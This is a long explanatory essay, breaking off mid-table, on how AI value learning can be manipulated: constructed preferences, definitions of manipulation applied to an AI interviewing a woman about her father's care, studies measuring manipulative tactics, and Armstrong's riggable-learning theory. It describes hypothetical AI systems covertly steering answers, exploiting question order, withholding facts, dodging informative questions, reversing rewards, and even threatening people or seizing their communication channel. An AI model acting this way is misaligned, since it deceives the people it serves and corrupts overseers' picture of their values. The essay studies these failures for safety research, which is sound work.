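In practice, Armstrong thinks the AI could ask only one question, or perhaps two, before her attitude to the violin changed. It would have to infer the rest from her reactions to other things. Suppose it asks in the evening and mentions that the violin is handmade, and she names a price of 7. If it has learned that her evening prices run 20 percent above her average and that "handmade" adds another 10 percent, it can estimate her general price as 7 ÷ (1.2 × 1.1), or about 5.3. If it decides that her taste for handmade things is real, it should correct only for the time of day, which gives about 5.8.

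One reader questioned whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since people usually think that opinions improve with longer consideration. This seems right for some subjects. A woman may value her first reaction to a question about Neanderthals less than the view she would reach after an evening's thought. Armstrong's rule protects her from the AI but also leaves out some of her own reflection.

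The noise experiments raise a harder problem, because a person's first answer is free from the influence of earlier questions but is also the one that an arbitrary number moves most. Ariely and colleagues' students asked for 33.5 cents when the first question mentioned 10 cents, and for 72.8 when it mentioned 90. An AI that imagined asking both questions equally often would settle on about 53 cents. If three quarters of its imagined questions mentioned 10 cents, it would settle on about 43. Someone has to choose the mixture, and they can't tell from the person's own reactions which one is right.

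### Turchin's objections

Alexey Turchin, another writer on AI safety, doubts that people have values of the kind value learning requires. The approach assumes that there is a stable, finite set of facts about each person that predicts her choices and is also morally good. He regards "human values" as a useful description rather than a real object, and thinks they predict behaviour badly, are not automatically good, and cannot be separated from the mind that has them. He would rather have an AI obey laws, shared norms and instructions than serve a model of one person's values.

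A reader replied that an AI can be sure of a good deal without any such theory, since almost everyone almost always wants to avoid sudden injury or the death of someone they love. That limits the damage from constructed preferences, because an AI could protect these basic needs while still unsure about the price of a violin.

Turchin objects that a person's answer to a one-step hypothetical may be invented. A woman might answer the question about Neanderthals at random and later find reasons why her answer is true. Armstrong partly agrees, and expects answers about unfamiliar subjects to contradict each other more than everyday answers do. But Armstrong argues that they would not be completely random, and that the AI could learn something from how they varied with timing and wording. Armstrong adds that later rationalising hardly matters, because the AI would not actually ask most of the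 questions.

That reply covers only the questions the AI doesn't ask. To estimate her answers to those, the AI needs her real answers to some others, and the experiments on choice suggest that she may then adjust her views to fit the answers she gave. An assistant that asked one question a week could still influence her a good deal over months.

Turchin also objects that the mental model may not exist until someone asks. A person offered tea or coffee may picture a large coffee and a small tea, and choose the coffee for its size. A different wording might have led her to picture something else. On this view, Armstrong has moved the difficulty from values to mental models without showing that the models are any more stable. Armstrong replies that she does bring something to the question, which may include tastes, a general liking for pleasure, and preferences about how to make such choices.

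These would often settle the matter, but not always. If she likes tea and coffee equally and doesn't care how she decides between them, the AI has no further preference to find, and either drink will do. Unfortunately, the same could happen with an important question, such as whether to have a child.

### Wanting to believe whatever is convincing

Many preferences are conditional. Someone who wants to eat something different from what she has eaten all week may choose an apple today and an orange tomorrow without contradicting herself. People can also have conditional preferences about their beliefs, such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument for it.

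An AI that argues well could meet that condition for many positions, including opposite ones, and then say that she had wanted each change of mind. Armstrong would therefore count a conditional preference only if a small amount of information can meet its condition and is unlikely to manipulate her. The preference would count for more if it fitted a consistent account of who she is or wants to be. The limit on information rules out months of persuasion but not a single well-chosen argument, so the AI would still have to judge whether that argument was manipulative.

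Once the AI has its estimates, it groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, and adds them up according to their weights. Her meta-preferences can raise or lower those weights. Armstrong says the result is synthesised rather than learned, because people have no fully consistent preferences for an AI to discover. The aim is an adequate summary that covers their contradictions and avoids disasters. Different ways of combining the same estimates would give different summaries, and the AI could not check any of them against a true original.

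She may also reject the summary. Armstrong expects people to resist a machine that tells them what they really want, and once suggested that if the summary were safe enough, the AI's designers might want it to nudge people subtly towards the summary. A reader pointed out that anyone who discovered the nudging would trust the AI less and might rebel more. Nudging would also defeat the purpose of the short first questions, which was to stop the AI from changing the person it was studying.

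### Training people to give answers the AI can use

An AI that learns from people's comparisons has to assume a rule connecting what they want to the answers they give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried to get people to answer as the rule assumes, rather than looking for a rule that better fits how people already answer. They deliberately used the effect of a question on its answer, which most researchers treat as a fault to remove.

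Their participants compared short paths in a game where a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One rule assumes that people prefer the path that collects more points. Another assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning that it wastes less of what the vehicle could have earned:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{points on the path} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

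Here V* is the most the vehicle can still earn from a given place. Suppose each path is four moves long and the vehicle starts eight moves from its destination, so V* at the start is 50 − 8 = 42.

| Path | Points on the path | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for two coins, ending eight moves away | −2 | 42 | 2 |
| Straight ahead, ending four moves away | −4 | 46 | 0 |

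Someone who judges by points prefers the detour, and someone who judges by regret prefers to go straight ahead. If the AI assumes the wrong rule, it will misread what the person is trying to achieve.

The researchers tried showing the relevant figure beside each path, teaching people to calculate it, and changing only the wording of the question. They compared each group with people who got no such help.

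| Method | People per group | Moved answers towards points | Moved answers towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not reliably |

The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by points, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The wording did not always have the intended effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead made answers fit the regret rule significantly better.

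In most of the tests, the AI learned a better reward function from the altered answers. A clear exception was people trained to calculate points, who followed that rule closely but whose answers gave the AI worse results than those of untrained people. Making answers fit the algorithm's assumption therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will learn what people want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they influence how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is plausible within the game, because they taught everyone beforehand what coins, moves and the destination were worth. Two people can accept the same scoring and still answer differently if one thinks about points so far and the other about good driving. Changing the question makes clear which of these they should report, and the AI can interpret the answer accordingly.

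Outside the game, people aren't told how to score their options. Suppose a woman is comparing two plans for the care of her elderly father. If an AI asks which has the better immediate outcome, she can answer truthfully and still prefer the other plan. The question changes what the AI measures, and the AI errs only if it treats her answer as her whole preference. But if it first trains her for an hour to judge plans by their immediate outcomes, she may still judge them that way when she decides. A habit of judging can persist after the task that taught it. In the experiment, training people to count points affected their answers in a second game with different scoring.

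Researchers could look for such a change by asking trained and untrained people the ordinary question some weeks later. If the two groups still differed, the training would have changed more than how people expressed themselves. But if the woman had no settled view about her father's care before the training, researchers could not tell even from this test which answer she would have reached without the training, because the untrained group would also have formed its views while answering a question.

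## Telling manipulation apart from informing

If a person has no settled view on something, almost any conversation about it will help her form one. An AI that avoided all influence could not interview her about it, so its designers need a way to tell objectionable influence from ordinary influence.

Suppose the woman from the previous section is deciding whether her elderly father should move into a care home or come to live with her. An AI interviews her to find out what she values. A care home is easier for it to arrange, so it will score higher if she turns out to prefer one, and it doesn't tell her this. It might do any of five things:

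1. It asks a leading question, such as "You wouldn't want him to be alone all day, would you?"
2. It gives her true but selective facts, telling her how often old people fall at home but not how often they fall in care homes.
3. It puts a thought experiment to her that she has never considered, asking her to imagine that she is eighty and her own daughter is making the decision.
4. It exposes a contradiction. She has said that her father should decide for himself, and also that she would overrule him if he made an unsafe choice. It questions her patiently until she gives up one of these views.
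5. It asks how tired she is before it asks where her father should live, because people who hear the questions in this order more often choose a care home.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves her no reasonable alternative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the main attempts to define manipulation and finds counterexamples to each.

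On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow because it excludes guilt trips, whose victims go on thinking. A broader definition, covering any influence that works by something other than reasons, would wrongly include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Philosophers could count suitable emotions as reasons, but they would then have to say which emotions are suitable, which is close to the original question.

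Others define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or misplaced attention. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello suspicious and jealous without good cause. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, and a teenager who nags a parent for a phone tricks nobody. Supporters of this account also disagree about who decides what is faulty. If only the influencer's opinion counts, an AI that sincerely overestimated the danger of falls at home would not be manipulating the woman, even if the facts it gave her were misleading.

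Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure, which makes refusing unpleasant but not unpleasant enough to count as coercion. For example, a patient may take a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. This account doesn't cover Iago, who can mislead Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

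*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Nagging and obvious guilt trips are again counterexamples. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use an obvious guilt trip have usually tried to hide it and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager who wants a phone doesn't try to hide it.

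AI research nevertheless often defines manipulation as hidden influence. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, counts influence as manipulation only if it is covert and interferes with rational deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an AI that covertly steers a user towards an objective the user doesn't know about. These definitions differ on what must be hidden, which matters in the interview because the woman may notice what the AI is doing without knowing why.

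Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen thinks the cases resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Noggle is more hopeful and proposes that all manipulation works by causing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's better judgement.

### Looking for manipulation in a machine

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses how researchers might detect each one, but does not settle on a single definition.

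An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, which shows the AI's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the reward. In the care example, one arrow runs from the AI's questions to the woman's preference, and another from her preference to the AI's reward. The AI can therefore increase its reward by changing what she wants. But it may never learn to do so, and the diagram can be hard to draw. For instance, it's hard to separate her belief that her father will fall from her preference for safety. An AI can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, so researchers have to look at its training data as well as its reward.

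Carroll and colleagues say an AI has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some goal, whether or not it is conscious. One test of intent is whether the AI had alternatives, foresaw the result and gained from it, but this requires knowing what the AI expects to happen, which researchers often can't read from its internal workings. Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the AI adapts. Suppose opening with a question about tiredness no longer led the person to answer "care home". If the AI then switched to a question that did, this would be good evidence that it was aiming at that answer.

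Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Researchers could ask her whether the AI influenced her, but she may be mistaken, or may say yes only because the question suggests it. They could instead measure how well she understands the AI, for example by asking her to predict what it will do.

To measure harm, researchers have to compare how the woman fares with how she would have fared otherwise. If they compare her with how she was before the interview, they will treat every change as suspect, including anything useful she learned. They could instead estimate how she would have changed without the AI. But then they must decide whether "without the AI" means no advice, a brochure or a talk with her brother, and whether the change she would have undergone anyway was good.

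*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured an AI's tactics separately from its effects. In this Google DeepMind study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health supplements. About two thirds of them discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The rest of the participants read cards that also favoured one side.

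In the conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. So counting tactics is a poor way to estimate an AI's effect on people. Measuring only the effect, however, doesn't distinguish manipulation from informing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a sound argument would raise that score as much as a trick would.

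Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including guilt, false promises and false urgency, but not selective facts. The cards also favoured one side, so selective information was part of the baseline in their study.

### Changes a person would accept

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. Preference change is the broadest and covers any change in what a person likes or dislikes. They do not define the other two exactly, but they argue that ethics has to consider a person's "preference-change preferences", her preferences about how her preferences form. For example, she might be happy to grow to like opera by learning about it, but object to being hypnotised into liking it.

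This suggests that a change is permissible if it happens in a way she would accept. Franklin and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to influences that people are unaware of because these keep them from understanding why they want what they want. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character pass this test, while manipulation and induced addiction do not. Franklin and colleagues add that the influence should be in the person's interest and help her towards her own goals.

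This approach usefully lets the answer differ from person to person, since some people enjoy having their views challenged and others hate it. But people can't explain where many of their harmless preferences come from. Someone may love the smell of a soap because her grandmother used it, and not remember that, though nobody manipulated her. So a hidden cause isn't enough to make an influence manipulative, and something about the influencer seems to matter too.

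The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence shows people real reasons. On this view, a manipulator need not wish to mislead anyone. The view would cover a program that tries thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention, even if its designers never meant to exploit anyone.

### How the definitions judge the five cases

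The table applies these definitions to the interview. "Bypasses reason" has its looser meaning here, and "hidden influence" means the woman could not easily notice how the AI influences her.

| | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | She would reject the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No | Probably |
| Selective facts | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
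| New thought experiment | Perhaps | No | No | No | Depends on her |
| Exposing a contradiction | No | No | Perhaps | No | Probably not |
| Order chosen for its effect | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |

The leading question gives her no reason to choose a care home, and it makes disagreeing with the AI embarrassing. It is the crudest of the five, but it doesn't count as hidden influence because it is easy to notice.

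Selective facts are more troublesome. If the AI leaves out half of a comparison, she may reach the wrong conclusion even after thinking carefully about everything it told her. A definition of manipulation that covers only failures of reasoning would exclude this case. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies did more to persuade people than tailoring the replies to them. A rule that allowed any true statement would therefore still let an AI use one of its most effective means of influence.

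Imagining herself at eighty works partly through her feelings, but so do appeals to the Golden Rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. But Franklin and colleagues point out that the way an unfamiliar dilemma is presented often changes how people resolve it. The AI could instead have asked her to imagine how her father would feel on his first night among strangers. Either thought experiment might be fair, but if the AI picks the one that favours a care home, it is selecting again, and she can't see the one it left out.

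Exposing the contradiction in her views can steer her, even though it seems the most respectable of the five methods. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people want their ethical views to be consistent, so she might well be grateful. But consistency doesn't tell her which view to give up. Suppose her father wants to live with her, and she thinks this would be unsafe. She will choose the care home if she gives up the view that he has a right to decide, but he will move in with her if she gives up the view that she may overrule him. An AI is steering her if it stops asking questions as soon as she drops the view that conflicts with the outcome it favors, even if every question was fair.

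Asking about her tiredness first is a hidden influence on her. It may lead her to give her tiredness more weight than it deserves, which would be trickery. But she may have been ignoring it for months, and asking about it first may help her give it the right weight.

The verdicts change if the AI's aim is what has to be hidden, as in the definition from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. All five cases could then be manipulation, because she doesn't know that the AI gains if she prefers a care home. The verdicts change again if manipulation has to be harmful, as it does under a definition that requires all four of the features described by Carroll and colleagues. Under that definition, the AI wouldn't have manipulated her if the order of the questions led her to a home where her father was happy. Akbulut and colleagues would still count it as a harm if the AI had deliberately got around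 her reasoning, whatever the outcome.

### Whether the AI must know her values first

Armstrong doubts that any definition can sharply separate manipulating from explaining. In *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, he points out that a good explainer simplifies, leaves things out and emphasises whatever will help the listener understand, as does a clever manipulator. An AI could manipulate someone by saying only true things, or even by telling them the whole truth in a carefully chosen order. The difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.

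A reader replied that even this is not enough, and gave an example that also works for care homes. Suppose the woman thinks home A is worth 1 to her father and home B is worth 2. Both estimates are too high: A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.67. The AI gives her so much accurate information about B that her estimate of it falls to 0.67. She now understands B better and A no worse than before, but she switches to A, which is the worse home.

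To avoid this, the AI would have to give her the facts that matter for her choice, and which facts matter depends on what she values. Leaving out the visiting hours is a helpful simplification if she cares only about safety, but a serious omission if she cares most about seeing her father often. So the AI seems to need to know her values already in order to learn them without manipulating her.

Choosing facts by their value of information to her, as another reader suggested, again depends on her values. That measure, from the section on asking questions, is calculated from what each outcome is worth to her.

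Armstrong answers that defining manipulation requires some knowledge of human values, but not complete knowledge. The AI can know that the woman would object to a false price without knowing how she weighs her father's safety against his independence. Designers could also ban some extreme practices. The AI could then start with a rough model of her preferences, use it to rule out unacceptable questions and explanations, and improve it as she answers.

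This seems workable for blatant cases, but early mistakes could persist. If the rough model wrongly implies that she cares only about safety, the AI may keep leaving out facts about her father's friends, and she may never say anything that corrects the model. A rough model would also help little in deciding which of two thought experiments was fairer.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people think of manipulation in terms of free will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of hers. But all her desires have earlier causes, including her upbringing and biology. The better an AI can predict her, the harder it is to say what leaving the decision to her would mean. If an AI knew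 which answer she would give after each possible order of questions, it would knowingly choose her answer when it chose the order. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

### Whether consent settles the matter

The AI could ask the woman whether she is willing to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. For example, a student might ask a recommendation system to get her to learn more mathematics.

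But consent can't define manipulation by itself, because ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. If the AI used a leading question to get her to agree to the interview, her agreement would count for little. We therefore need to be able to recognise manipulation before we can tell whether her consent is valid.

Consent also fails when a person can't foresee how she will change. Suppose the woman agrees to an hour of questions, expecting to sort out the costs and the travelling, and by the end she no longer believes that children owe their parents any care. She agreed to the questions, but she never considered that they might change this belief, and perhaps she could not have imagined holding her new view.

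The AI could warn her that people who have this conversation often come to feel less obliged to their parents. But people tend to follow what others have decided, so the warning might itself push her that way. A vaguer warning, that she may change in ways nobody can predict, would be honest but would give her little information to consider.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want to change and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Her two answers could conflict, because before the interview she would probably have been horrified at the thought of losing her sense of duty, and afterwards she may be relieved to be rid of it. A later section considers which answer should count.

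A person's consent is more useful for methods than for results. She can decide whether the AI should challenge her or present both sides, and when it should stop, without knowing where the interview will lead. But she can't meaningfully agree to an order of questions chosen for its effect unless the AI tells her that effect, and the order may then stop working.

### Influence that people are owed

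An AI can influence a person's answers by staying silent, so having it say as little as possible is not necessarily the cautious choice. Suppose the AI knows that the care home a woman likes will close in six months. If it doesn't tell her, she will say she prefers that home, and the AI will record a preference that depends on her not knowing about the closure.

The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of influencing others too much. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, for example by withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. Telling the woman about the closure would change what she wants, but she would have good reason to complain if the AI kept it from her.

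Some proposed safeguards against manipulation would also discourage an AI from informing a person. Byrnes discusses a stopgap by the researcher Max Harms, which penalises an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage even harmless help, such as talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse than Harms allows, because plain facts can also change what a person wants.

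Making the AI indifferent to what she ends up believing wouldn't solve the problem either. Byrnes points out that a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice where she is confused and try again. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a system for choosing mathematics exercises would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. So intending to change someone's mind is not by itself a sign of manipulation. It matters more whether the AI would be equally willing to help her understand something that lowered its own score, such as a good reason for her father to live with her.

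Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation's results somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent death rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded subway car to answer people who think that deliberately choosing the more persuasive description isn't manipulative because the surgeon must choose one. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still has no right to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, the AI has to ask about the woman's tiredness either before or after it asks where her father should live, but it could pick the order at random instead of picking the one that makes her easier to satisfy.

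## When an AI gains by steering what it learns

The AI in the care-home interview could raise its score by steering the woman's answers, even if nobody had built it to deceive her. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls such steering "motivated value selection".

An AI that can predict people's answers has many ways to steer what it learns. It can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word a question ambiguously. It can also choose its examples. Many people would pull a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several, but would not push someone in front of the train to save the same people. An AI that generalises from simple cases could present whichever case leads to the conclusion that gives it the highest score. In extreme cases, it could threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and send itself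 the answers.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's standard example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should give people cake and that it should give them death. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If cake is right, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing. If death is right, each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. The AI can first ask its programmer without losing any value, and the answer will settle which is right.

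Suppose the AI doesn't ask. *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains that an AI that will learn nothing more can average two equally likely reward functions into one. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so the AI causes three deaths.

Whether the AI asks the programmer depends on how it values what it would do after hearing the answer. A naive AI judges those actions by its present values. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking. The AI prefers not to ask because its later self would act on different values.

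The rule from the first section corrects this by judging each outcome by the values that would be correct in that outcome. A cake baked after the answer "cake" is worth 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" are worth 3. Under this rule, asking is worth 2, so the AI asks. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make the naive mistake without noticing, and says that Dewey's original paper on value learning mixed the two formulas.

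But suppose the corrected AI works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can still cause three deaths, worth 1.5.

| | Worth of asking | Worth of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive AI | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corrected AI that can't predict the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Corrected AI that expects "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

The AI in the last row knows what its programmer thinks, but its values change only when it hears the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. The same flaw can make an AI too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to hear an answer it could already predict.

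Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action, including doing nothing, can shift the verdict the AI expects to reach. For every candidate utility function u and every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid a)\right] = P(C(u))$$

Here P(C(u)) is the AI's current probability that u is correct, and the left side is the probability it expects to hold after taking action a. Ordinary beliefs follow a similar rule. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should believe it today. An AI that follows the rule can still learn a lot from asking. If it can't predict the answer, its probability for "cake" will go to either 0 or 1, but the average of the two is still 0.5. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

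A reader of *Cake, or death!*, a blog post on the same problem, suggested that the trouble comes from how the AI divides up the possible worlds. In Armstrong's version, a world in which the AI doesn't ask contains no answer, so it gives no information about what is right. If each world also specified what the programmer would say if asked, an AI that could predict the answer "cake" would know that cake is right, whether or not it asked.

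The remedy also needs strengthening to cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the AI can make three of one thing and one of the other, but won't find out which is easier until just before it acts. It expects to score 1.5 by making three of whatever is easy. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, it would make one of the right thing and score 1, so it has a reason not to listen. Yet the statement leaves cake and death equally likely to be right, so it satisfies the equation above. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h as well:

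$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\right] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

If the AI knows what the source will say, then once it learns that death is easy, it must conclude that cake is right, even if it never listened to the source. Armstrong did not know how to build an AI that meets this condition, and suspected the condition might be too strict to be useful. Designers might also want an AI that is keen to learn, at least early on. But rewarding it for becoming more certain would break the condition, because the AI would then have a reason to avoid anyone likely to make it doubt what it had learned.

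### A leading question about holidays

In the holiday example, the AI assigned a 60 percent probability to the woman preferring quiet to company. Booking holiday A without asking her had an expected value of 6.8. Asking first raised the expected value to 9.6 if her answer was perfectly reliable.

Suppose the AI finds a leading question to which everyone answers yes, such as "You must be longing for some peace?", and its designers told it to accept whatever she says. After she answers, it is certain that she likes quiet, so it books A and scores the full 10 for someone who likes quiet. This is more than it could score on average if it knew exactly what she wanted, because it can score at most 9 if she likes company.

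If the question changed only what she said, the holiday is really worth 6.8 on average, the same as if the AI had not asked. If the question made her love quiet, the holiday is worth 10 to the person she has become. A later section covers whether that counts in the AI's favour.

Suppose the leading question annoys her, making the holiday worth 0.3 less to her. The AI still prefers that question, which scores 9.7, to an honest one, which scores 9.6. But it could have booked A without asking, which would have been 0.3 better for her whether she liked quiet or company. The AI knowingly chooses an option that is worse for her on every view it considers possible, because the leading question brings about the view that gives it a high score.

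Armstrong's condition removes the AI's incentive to ask the leading question. The AI expects to conclude "quiet" with probability 0.6 if it asks honestly and with probability 1 if it asks the leading question. Because these probabilities differ, the condition rules out this way of learning. An AI that met the condition would still give "quiet" a probability of 0.6 after hearing "yes" to a question that everyone answers with yes. It would value the leading question at 6.8 minus the annoyance, and would not ask it.

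### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues later turned these ideas into a general theory. They define a learning process, written ρ, as any rule that takes a complete history of the AI's actions and observations, h<sub>n</sub>, and assigns a probability P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ) to each candidate reward function R. The definition is deliberately broad and covers even an AI that writes "death" on the ground and then reads this as its instructions.

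The AI chooses a policy π, which is a plan for what to do after every possible history so far. It picks the policy with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

Here ξ stands for the AI's initial beliefs about its environment. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history determines both how well the AI did and which reward function measures its performance. The AI can therefore raise its score either by performing better or by influencing which reward function is used.

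Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

A learning process is unriggable if the AI's policy makes no difference to the verdict it should expect. To state this exactly, Armstrong and colleagues blend the candidate reward functions in proportion to their probabilities after each history:

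$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point h<sub>m</sub> onwards, the expected blend

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the AI's actions don't alter. This means that there is a fixed rule η which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, and that the AI's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

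$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The child's way of learning can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child believes that | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
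| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the child can learn which career they favour by asking either one. But if the child knows that they disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing the career.

In the middle case, the child can't push the answer either way, but no fact about the parents settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, "banker" becomes certain, so any fixed rule for which career is right would have to pick "banker" for this family. If the child asks the father, "doctor" becomes certain, so the same rule would have to pick "doctor" for the same family, and it can't pick both.

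Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the AI considers a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the matching process can be very strange. In one version for the independent parents, if both would answer "banker", the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one. This gives the right averages but isn't a plausible description of what the parents want.

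It can also be hard to tell from a description whether a process is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a guide to the theory, describes an AI trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process, even though the AI may believe the liar, because it learns a fact about what that guard says. A more careful plan is to investigate until the AI is 99 percent sure which guard is honest, then accept that guard's answer, but this plan is riggable. If the AI is 98 percent sure, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it can stop investigating. It could even use the delay to force the guard to change the answer.

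### A learner that can't push the verdict but can reverse it

An unriggable learning process still allows some kinds of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the AI can switch the rewards without switching the sides, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when black wins.

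Switching leaves each reward function with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the AI has good reason to switch, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. It would then do the opposite of what the designers intended in every game.

Switching the rewards would violate the stricter condition in Armstrong's earlier paper. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability that the AI should want white to win is 1 if it leaves the rewards alone and 0 if it switches them. The average over heads and tails is the same in both cases.

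The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student who can influence her teacher might get early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones, without changing the overall share of early and late deadlines. Similarly, an AI serving many people could steer each person towards whatever is easy to provide for them, while the overall mix of preferences it reported looked normal.

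### A sure loss on every candidate

Riggable processes allow worse behaviour, as the leading question about holidays showed. Armstrong and colleagues say a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 point whichever career is right.

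| | Worth to a banker | Worth to a doctor | Answer | The child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
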